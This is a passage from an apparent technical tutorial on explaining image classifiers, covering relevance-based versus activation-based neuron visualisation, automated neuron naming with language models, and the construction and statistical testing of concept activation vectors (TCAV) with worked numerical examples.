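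$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x).$$

Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 3, 3 and 3 in one image and 0, 0, 9 and 0 in another. Ranking by sum puts the first image higher (12 against 9), while ranking by maximum puts the second higher (9 against 3). The sum therefore favours textures that cover much of the image, and the maximum favours small objects. The user doesn't know in advance which kind of pattern the channel detects.

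Relevance Maximization (RelMax) replaces activation with relevance:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x\,|\,\theta), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x\,|\,\theta).$$

The two rankings differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU($a_1 - a_2$) from the activations of two channels. In one image the activations are 5 and 6, so the neuron's output is 0 and it passes back no relevance. In another they are 3 and 1, so the output is 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, channel 1 receives 3 and channel 2 receives −1. ActMax selects the first image to represent channel 1, and RelMax selects the second. In one channel of a real network, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance was only 0.11.

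ActMax and RelMax can suggest quite different names for the same channel. For channel 350 in a high layer of VGG-16, ActMax returned brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. But the channel was most relevant to the classes of alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which suggests that the network used it for grey colouring and coarse, scaly texture. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top RelMax image, an alligator, with 5.1% of the total relevance, but only the 27th for the top ActMax image, an ambulance, with 0.8%.

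RelMax was also less sensitive than ActMax to the choice between sum and maximum. For channel 323, both RelMax sets and the ActMax sum showed maritime scenes, but the ActMax maximum returned mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, both RelMax sets and the ActMax maximum showed bow ties or neckties, while the ActMax sum showed round orange shapes. Agreement between sets makes a channel's name less arbitrary but doesn't prove it right. RelMax also leaves out images that activate the channel without helping the prediction, and its ranking depends on the propagation rule. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both ActMax and RelMax sets.

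### A different set for each class

The condition set $\theta$ includes the class from which the backward pass starts, so a channel can have a separate RelMax set for each class. For channel 457 in VGG-16, the general set contained many kinds of objects. Achtibat and colleagues then made one set for each of the three classes to which the channel contributed most on average: "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The images showed red berries, red stripes and the red flesh on a hen's head. The objects within each set were similar and easy to compare, and the only obvious feature shared by all three sets was the colour red.

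A channel's activation is the same whichever class is being explained. A user can restrict an ActMax search to photographs labelled "hen", but the channel may be responding to something other than the hen in those photographs, or may even lower the model's score for "hen".

### Reading the Northern Flicker prediction

The Northern Flicker prediction came from a ResNet34, a convolutional network trained on photographs of 200 bird species. Achtibat and colleagues examined the five most relevant channels in one of its middle layers.

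| Channel | Name given | Location on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | Dots | Torso |
| 10 | Red spot | Head, and a stripe in the tail |
| 187 | Black eyes | Head |
| 19 | Stripes-like | Wings |

The masked reference samples for channel 10 were all red, and those for channel 187 contained only black or brown eyes, so colour was evidently an important cue at the head. The ordinary heatmap could not show this. The samples also show how specific each piece of evidence is. Cats and dogs have black eyes too, so channel 187 alone would be weak evidence of the species.

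In the concept atlas, each patch has the colour of its most relevant channel, with dots in the colour of the runner-up. The dots made the red stripe in the flicker's tail visible. Patches can be left blank if their relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the highest value. An atlas shows ranks rather than amounts, though. If three channels have relevances of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 in a patch, the first gets the solid colour and the third isn't shown.

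An atlas can also show that an expected concept is missing. For a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 classified as "swimming trunks", the top five channels were related to the water and the man's upper body, skin and hair, but none were related to the trunks.

### How a wrong name arises

All these names are the researchers' own interpretations of a few pictures. Such interpretations can be wrong for several reasons besides a distracting object or background.

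A dataset may not contain the images needed to decide between two possible names for a channel. When Achtibat and colleagues searched only the bird photographs, the top images for channels 10 and 130 often showed whole birds of the same species, which had many features in common. They then added pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The new top images showed varied objects that shared only a red spot or a pattern of small dots.

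A handful of images may also show only one of the patterns a channel responds to. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the top 20 images for a neuron, crop them, sort the crops into clusters and name each cluster separately. A channel that responds to several patterns can therefore get several names.

Some channels may have no clear meaning. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five top channels pointed to the face, but Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what each one detected there. Ji and colleagues screen out unpromising neurons before naming the rest. They keep a neuron only if the ratio of its 99th-percentile activation to its median activation is above a threshold, which they set at 10.

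The most direct safeguard against a wrong name is to test it on new images. Ji and colleagues generate images from the proposed name and measure what share of them activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original dataset did. For one neuron, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the images that activated it most, but 26% of the images generated from the first name passed the test, compared with 98% from the second.

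### Names written by language models

Naming hundreds of channels by hand is slow, so *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) connects CRP to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4o first names the pattern shared by a channel's reference samples. It then receives the photograph to be explained, along with the channel's map and relevance, and describes how the pattern relates to the photograph and the predicted class. Finally, it summarizes the descriptions of the top five channels in a paragraph, working from the text alone so that it has less opportunity to add new claims.

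For a photograph of an American chameleon, the summary attributed 40.62% to "lizards", 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to scaly texture and 8.14% to circular holes, which GPT-4o matched to the animal's eye. These figures add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be shares among the five channels shown rather than of the whole prediction. The difference is large, since Achtibat and colleagues needed 58 channels on average to cover 85% of the relevance in a high layer of VGG-16.

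The second step can also make a doubtful name sound reasonable. In a photograph classified as "cheeseburger", a channel named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns" pointed to the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. That may be correct, but the instructions also allow GPT-4o to link a concept to an image that doesn't contain it, if the two often occur together in real life. GPT-4o can report a misidentification, but with so many permitted connections, it may still give a plausible explanation for a wrong name.

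Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations for eight images. The volunteers agreed in 78% of answers that the channel's name described a pattern in the reference samples, and in 61% that it matched the highlighted part of the original photograph. These figures were 94% and 85% for the top channel, but 70–77% and 52–58% for the other four. The volunteers rated the summaries helpful in 75% of answers, but more helpful than the separate descriptions in only 33%. They judged the names against the same top images that GPT-4o had used, so their agreement shows that the names were plausible but does not show whether they predict the channel's behaviour on other images.

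### Testing whether a name is correct

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why top images are not enough to determine what a neuron responds to. In their example, a neuron that responds only to pets is tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it activates on the first three.

| Name | Activating images that fit the name (recall) | Images fitting the name that activate the neuron (precision) | Overlap (images with both ÷ images with either) |
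|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a channel responds to pets, the names "pet" and "animal" score equally well on recall, which is all that can be measured from the activating images alone. On precision, "dog" scores as well as "pet". The study tested 18 measures by making a correct name artificially too narrow or too broad and checking whether its score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including overlap and the correlation between the name and the activations across all images. The study also recommends testing names on data that wasn't used to produce them.

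The test used by Ji and colleagues measures precision, so names that are too narrow can score well. In ResNet-50, another convolutional network, 45–58% of the pictures generated from earlier methods' names activated the neurons they described, against 86% for the new method. However, the new method discards names with below-average scores before computing the final figure. Without that step it reached 73%, still well above the earlier methods. Scores were lower for a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's pictures.

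*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names neurons using a loop in which a language model proposes a name, an image generator illustrates it, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. In one case this replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly. The names had an average AUC of 0.95, where chance is 0.5. AUC here measures how reliably generated pictures of the concept activate the neuron more than control images do, and it is among the measures that failed the checks. The average correlation between a neuron's activations and how well each image fitted the name, as scored by another model, was below 0.1 for every network.

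Human judgements give similar results. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) compared five automatic naming methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks. Raters marked which images contained the named concept, including images outside the neuron's top activations. The average correlation between these ratings and the neurons' activations ranged from only 0.12 to 0.19 across methods. Rating errors may have lowered these figures somewhat, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot test. The two methods based on large language models, DnD and MAIA, scored about 0.12 and did not beat simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because these two methods concentrate on the strongest activations, which makes their names too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more. The best method was the only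 one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

These tests all compare names with activations, but a RelMax name describes what the network uses a channel for. In one VGG-16 network, channel 361 activated most on thin white lines such as whiskers and spider webs, but its top RelMax images mostly showed written characters. The name "written characters" would do poorly in a test against activations but could still describe the channel's main use well. A fair test would compare the name with the channel's relevance across many images, including images not used to choose the name.

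## Building a vector for a concept you define

To build a concept activation vector (CAV), people first choose a concept and then compute a direction for it from examples. With CRP, they name a concept after finding its channel.

### From examples to a direction

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect concept examples, which show the concept, and non-concept examples, which are often random images from the training data.
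2. Choose a layer.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations for each input.
4. Compute a vector that points from the non-concept activations towards the concept activations, and scale it to length 1.
5. Check how well the vector separates concept from non-concept examples that played no part in step 4.
6. Sort other images by how well their activations line up with the vector, and look at both ends of the list.

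The examples of a concept don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the classes the network predicts. A user can therefore test a concept that nobody had thought of when the network was built.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Two striped images give (5, 1) and (3, 3), and two random images give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The average is (4, 2) for the striped images and (1, 2) for the random ones. The difference is (3, 0), so the unit vector is (1, 0). The second activation varies within each set but has the same average in both, so its component in the vector is 0.

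People compare two directions, or an image's activations with a CAV, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Ways to compute the vector

Kim and colleagues compute the vector by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier gives each input a score $s_i = w \cdot a_i + b$, where $a_i$ is the list of activations, and predicts "concept" if the score is positive. The weights $w$ are perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions, and they serve as the CAV. With labels $t_i$ of +1 for concept examples and −1 for the rest, the common classifiers differ in the average error they minimise:

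| Classifier | Error for one example |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | $\max(0,\ 1 - t_i s_i)$ |
| Logistic regression | $\log(1 + e^{-t_i s_i})$ |
| Ridge regression | $(t_i - s_i)^2$ |

Each usually adds a penalty for large weights. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary don't affect the SVM's weights, which depend only on the support vectors, the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

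Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the regression round. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. The slope for each activation is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. If the label takes the values 0 and 1, the slopes reduce to the difference between the two averages:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}.$$

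Here $\bar a_{+}$ is the average over the concept examples and $\bar a_{-}$ the average over the non-concept examples. This version is called Pattern-CAV.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of all the examples instead:

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_{-}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}\,(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}),$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the sizes of the two sets. The second form shows that FastCAV and Pattern-CAV differ only in length. In the striped example, FastCAV gives (1.5, 0) instead of (3, 0), and scaling to length 1 makes them identical.

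A classical method called Fisher discriminant analysis connects the averages to the classifiers. Its weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each set. If they vary equally in all directions and independently of one another, $\Sigma^{-1}$ changes only the length, and the result is the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that an SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's method applied to the support vectors alone. When there are far more activations than examples, most examples become support vectors, so under these conditions the SVM and FastCAV agree. Real activations rarely vary equally in all directions, and this is where the methods part.

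### When a perfect separator points the wrong way

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = t + d$ and $a_2 = d$, where $t$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $d$ is noise unrelated to the concept. The class logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$. Four images cover the combinations of $t$ = 0 or 1 with $d$ = 0 or 2.

| Concept $t$ | Noise $d$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
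| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Subtracting $a_2$ from $a_1$ cancels the noise and leaves $t$, so the direction (1, −1) separates the images perfectly. An SVM finds this direction. The images with the concept average (2, 1) and those without it average (1, 1), so the difference of means is (1, 0). This direction is a worse classifier, because no threshold on $a_1$ alone gets more than three of the four images right.

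The logit equals $t + 3d$, so adding the concept to any image raises it by 1. A CAV analysis measures this effect by multiplying the logit's gradient, here (1, 2), by the unit vector:

$$\text{separator: } \frac{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt 2} \approx -0.71, \qquad \text{difference of means: } 1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0 = 1 .$$

With the perfect separator, the user would wrongly conclude that the concept counts against the class, because moving along (1, −1) lowers $a_2$, which adding the concept never does. The negative weight on $a_2$ helps detect the concept in noisy activations, but it doesn't describe how the concept changes them.

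The difference of means works only if the noise is unrelated to the concept. If $d$ were usually higher in the concept examples, the averages would differ in $a_2$ as well, and the vector would include some of the noise.

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in trained networks. They inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. By comparing the same image with and without the concept, they measured how the concept changed the activations, then compared each CAV with that change. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the measured change than the SVM weights were. The SVM weights separated the two sets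 better.

This comparison favors the difference of means, which estimates the average change in activations. But a user needs to know that same change to predict how the output will respond when the concept appears.

The scale of the activations also distorts classifier weights. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, its weight in unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller, even though the concept now changes that activation much more. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations first brought the weights closer to the true direction, but they note that people often skip this step. The difference of means was still closer with every kind of rescaling they tried.

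The choice of vector affected how well researchers could stop networks from relying on the timestamp. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV, then tested it on images that all contained a timestamp. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 28% to 36% with the SVM weights and to 69% with the difference of means, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 81% and 80%, respectively. The gap between the two methods was narrower for EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network (54% against 61%). For a ResNet18 trained on the X-rays, logistic regression did better than the difference of means (74% against 67%).

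Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether an input contains the concept, as in a model that scores a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. The difference of means is the safer default for measuring how an output responds to a concept.

FastCAV is also much faster than an SVM. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two on large image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random images for each vector. For a ResNet-50, one vector took an average of 1.1 seconds with FastCAV and 135 seconds with the SVM. Accuracy was similar, at 89% for FastCAV and 87% for the SVM. When they replaced the random images with a new set, the old and new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.40 for the SVM.

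The two methods produced fairly similar vectors, with average cosines between 0.81 and 0.90 across the networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that FastCAV can replace the SVM and lead to equivalent insights. That may hold for most concepts, but two vectors with a cosine of 0.84 are still about 33 degrees apart. In the four-image example, the two vectors are 45 degrees apart and led to opposite answers.

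### What accuracy tells the user

A vector has to be checked on held-out images, because its accuracy on the images used to compute it means little. A layer with 100,352 activations has so many dimensions that a linear classifier can separate 140 images perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV. On held-out images, a vector for a meaningless set should be right about half the time.

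The two held-out sets should also be of similar size. Schnoor and colleagues point out that accuracy can be misleading when one set is much larger. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 others, a classifier that labels everything as non-concept is 99% accurate. AUC, the probability that a random concept example scores higher than a random non-concept example, avoids this problem because its chance level is 50% regardless of the set sizes.

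High held-out accuracy shows that the layer encodes some difference between the two sets, but that difference may not be the one the user had in mind. The four images demonstrate that the vector can still fail to point along the change the concept causes. High accuracy also doesn't show that any class depends on the concept.

Sorting images along the vector helps with the last of these. Kim and colleagues built a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures contained suits and ties. When they sorted photographs of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. If a CAV for "striped" put zebras first and striped shirts last, the user would know that the examples contained too many animals.

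### How many examples to collect

Random non-concept examples make the vector itself partly random. For the difference of means, the size of this effect follows from the variance of an average. With $M$ concept examples and $N$ non-concept examples, all drawn independently,

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{+})}{M} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{-})}{N}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries before rescaling, and each trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the activations in that set.

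Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study the case where the concept set is fixed and only the random examples change, which leaves the second term. They prove that for logistic regression the variance also falls as 1/$N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. This holds if the vector converges as $N$ grows and the random examples surround the concept examples' average in every direction. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many random examples.

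To test this, they increased $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each size and repeated the procedure ten times. They used image classifiers, a network that predicts income from tabular data, language models, and models that combine images and text. Variance fell roughly as 1/$N$ in all four settings, but the fitted curves have the form $a/N + b$, so the variance levels off at $b$. The following values come from their curves for one layer of a ResNet-50.

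| Method | Variance at $N$ = 10 | Variance at $N$ = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A strict 1/$N$ law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes close, but the SVM barely improves with the extra images. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the SVM's instability to its training procedure, which relearns the whole boundary each time and is itself partly random. For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the available computing power allows.

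Random examples cannot make up for a small concept set, though. If each set's covariance matrix has a trace of 1, then 30 concept examples and 30 random ones give a variance of 0.067. Using 300 random examples lowers it to 0.037, but adding more can never bring it below 0.033. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed that more concept examples also make the vector more stable, and Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, averages about 50.

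A stable vector can still be wrong. If every "striped" example is a zebra, adding more zebras only makes the vector a more precise estimate of the wrong concept. A stable vector also doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score, because a small change in the vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity that is close to zero.

### Choosing the non-concept examples

A CAV describes a difference between two sets of examples, so the non-concept examples shape its meaning as much as the concept examples do. Nicolson and colleagues showed how much this matters in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. They built CAVs for 12 expert-labelled clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and for three features that should not affect a diagnosis: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images of the concept for each CAV and repeated the procedure with 30 random seeds.

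With random images as the non-concept set, the clinical CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, which is close to guessing. Nicolson and colleagues then used images that the experts had labelled "absent" for the concept, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. The CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80–90%, probably because these concepts are visually simpler.

The vectors built with "absent" images had a strange pattern of similarities, even though these images seem like a better choice than random skin photographs, which may contain the concept. Opposite concepts often had the most similar vectors. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or below with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random images, so Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it came from the shared "absent" set.

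In a constructed example, one activation responds to the presence of vessels and another to their irregularity. The average activations are (0, 0) for images without vessels, (3, −1) for regular vessels and (3, 1) for irregular ones. Relative to the images without vessels, the two concepts have the vectors (3, −1) and (3, 1), whose cosine is 0.8 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels.

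Nicolson and colleagues therefore don't trust either set of clinical CAVs, even though the second is more accurate. With both sets, the TCAV scores made it look as if irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, so a user who looked only at the scores might have taken them as evidence that the network reasons like an expert.

Comparing the concept with more similar examples can remove the shared part. In the constructed example, subtracting the regular average from the irregular one gives (0, 2), which represents irregularity alone. Kim and colleagues call such a vector a relative CAV. To isolate stripes, they use dotted and meshed textures as the non-concept examples, so that both sets contain textures. The test is then narrower, measuring whether the class responds to stripes rather than to dots or mesh.

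The layout of the concept examples can also affect the CAV. The CAV for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the examples and recomputed the CAV, its accuracy rose, which suggests that the borders in the original examples were too often on the same side. The new CAV still gave more weight to the top, so the network itself may represent borders unevenly.

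### The same concept from two datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Both sets of vectors separated their own images well, with an average AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 0 means the directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and slightly below zero for "rock". If each vector captured its concept, the two should have pointed in similar directions.

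Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the difference between the image collections. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, which may also have contributed to the disagreement. In the four-image example, the noise raised both activations, and the perfect separator was (1, −1). Suppose the noise in a second dataset raises $a_1$ and lowers $a_2$, so that $a_1 = t + d$ and $a_2 = -d$. The perfect separator is now (1, 1). The two separators have a cosine of 0, although both read the same concept without error. The difference of means is (1, 0) in both datasets. They did not compare ways of computing the vector, so their result doesn't show how much of the disagreement would remain with the difference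 of means.

The researchers advise using examples that resemble the network's training data, and suggest a way to measure the mismatch. They retrained only the network's last layer, separately on images from ADE20k and Pascal, with the network's original predictions as the target. If the images had closely matched the training data, the retrained layer should have reproduced nearly all of those predictions. It reproduced 76% with ADE20k and 64% with Pascal, so ADE20k was the better match, though still imperfect.

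### Choosing the layer

How accurately a CAV detects a concept can depend on the layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and, after every pass through the data, computed CAVs for textures at the end of each of the network's four blocks. They ranked the textures by how early in training and how accurately the CAVs detected them. "Wave" came first in the first block but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in all four blocks. In the melanoma network, the CAVs for dark corners and dark borders were less accurate in later layers, which keep less information about position.

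The layer with the highest accuracy is a reasonable place to start, but several layers often score about equally well. In another ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. But only the CAV from a late layer suggested that stripes contributed to predictions of "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers showed no effect.

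CAVs from different layers can disagree even if neither is faulty. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of exactly the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to have this form, so CAVs from different layers test somewhat different versions of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers and drawing a conclusion only if the CAVs agree.

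### Vectors in language models

The same steps work for text, with words or passages in place of images. For tests on film reviews, Wenkmann and Garreau built CAVs for positive, negative and neutral adjectives in SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model. They chose the adjectives by hand, used random texts as non-concept examples, and recorded activations in two of the model's layers. As with images, the vectors became more stable with more random texts.

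Non-concept examples need to be chosen with the same care. A vector that separates short lists of positive adjectives from whole film reviews may partly represent whether the text is a list of adjectives. Using the neutral adjectives as the non-concept set would remove that difference and leave a vector closer to positive sentiment.

Researchers also change a language model's behaviour by adding such vectors to its activations, or subtracting them, while it generates text. The vector must then match how the concept changes the activations, so the argument for using the difference of means instead of a separator applies here too.

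## Measuring how sensitive a class is to a concept

A CAV is the direction in which a layer's activations change when a concept appears. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures whether a class's logit rises or falls when the activations move in that direction.

### From one image to a class

Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for input $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ as

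$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1. To compute it, one multiplies each entry of the logit's gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the products.

In the small example with striped images, the CAV was (1, 0). Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as

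$$h = 2\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 3) - 0.5\,a_1 .$$

A zebra photograph with activations (3, 2) has a logit of 2.5. Raising $a_1$ by 0.1 raises the logit to 2.65, so the sensitivity is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. In a photograph with activations (1, 1), the first term is zero and stays zero after a small change. Only the last term contributes, so the sensitivity is −0.5.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity:

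$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } X_k \text{ with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of inputs in } X_k}.$$

$X_k$ is the set of inputs labelled with class $k$. If $X_k$ consists of four photographs with activations (3, 2), (4, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1), the sensitivities are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept raises the logit for almost all the class's inputs, and a score near 0 usually means it lowers the logit for almost all of them. A score near 0.5 means the concept's effect has no consistent direction.

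Sensitivity measures how adding a little more of the concept would change the logit. A photograph without stripes can therefore have a high sensitivity to stripes. Sensitivity does not measure how much existing stripes contributed to the logit.

### Comparing the score with chance

Even a meaningless set of images yields a CAV and therefore a TCAV score. To rule out such results, Kim and colleagues recompute the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. They then run a two-sided t-test on the scores and keep the concept only if the average differs significantly from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, in this case two.

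The test removed at least one misleading result. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but its CAVs failed the test. Among the concepts whose CAVs passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. They compute 30 CAVs from the concept examples, each with a different random set, and compute the random CAVs from pairs of random sets. They then use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, to check whether the average scores differ. They call the average score of the random CAVs the null score.

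The null score is usually close to 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. But a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive" whichever way the vector points, so zeros lower the null score. If a fifth of the images had zero gradients, the null score would be 0.4, and a concept scoring 0.45 would be slightly above chance even though its score is below 0.5.

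Statistical significance also depends on the number of runs. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 30 runs, the t-statistic is 0.03/(0.2/√30) ≈ 0.8, which is far from significant. With 500 runs it is about 3.4, which is highly significant, even though the concept is no more important. The user therefore needs to report the average score as well as the test result.

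Testing many concepts also makes false positives more likely. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts on six classes in one network, which makes 96 combinations in each layer. At a threshold of 0.05, about five of these would pass by chance if none of the concepts mattered. They used a threshold of 0.01, which reduces the expected number to about one. A full Bonferroni correction for 96 tests would require a threshold of about 0.0005.

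None of these tests can detect a badly chosen concept set, such as one where every striped example is a zebra, because every run uses the same concept examples.

### Scores from relative CAVs

A relative CAV uses examples of another concept in place of random images, which changes the meaning of the score. Suppose brown hair raises a class logit by 3 and black hair raises it by 2. Moving from black to brown then raises the logit by 1, as it also would if brown hair lowered the logit by 1 and black hair lowered it by 2. A high relative score therefore shows that brown hair tends to give a higher logit than black hair, but not whether brown hair raises the logit at all. Reversing the comparison reverses the vector, so a score of 0.8 for brown against black becomes 0.2 for black against brown, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

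Many of the best-known TCAV results are relative scores. Kim and colleagues compared stripes with dots and zigzags for zebras, so their result shows that stripes mattered more than the other two textures.

### The experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues ran these tests at every layer of GoogLeNet and in the last three layers of Inception V3, a related network. They confirmed that stripes mattered for zebras and found that the concept "Siberian husky" mattered for dogsleds. For ping-pong balls, the network was sensitive to a particular race, which supported an earlier finding about that class. The effect of race grew stronger towards the output, whereas the effect of stripes on "zebra" appeared in earlier layers.

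These results are plausible, but nobody knew for certain what the networks relied on, so Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they could estimate it. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, every cab had the caption "cab"; at a noise level of 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

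They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network should remain accurate on these if it relied on the picture, but not if it relied on the caption. For the TCAV scores, they computed one CAV from pictures of each class and another from captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled.

The scores closely matched the accuracies. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the picture concept had a high score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score both rose as the captions became noisier. Kim and colleagues also used these networks to test how much people could learn from saliency maps.

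However, accuracy without captions is only an approximate standard, because a network might use the caption when there is one and the picture when there isn't. Such a network would stay accurate in this test even though captions normally influenced its predictions.

The third experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form) based on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

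The score is consistent with the errors but does not explain them by itself. It shows that the aneurysms raise the logit for grade 1, which alone would make a prediction of grade 1 more likely. To explain why the model predicted grade 2 instead, one would have to show that the aneurysms raise the grade 2 logit by more.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on adversarial images, which are altered to deceive a network. They made one from random noise and another from a photograph of something else, and the network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence. However, the images' TCAV scores for the concepts differed from those of real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores might serve as a warning sign, but say this may not be enough for a defence.

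### When counting signs misleads

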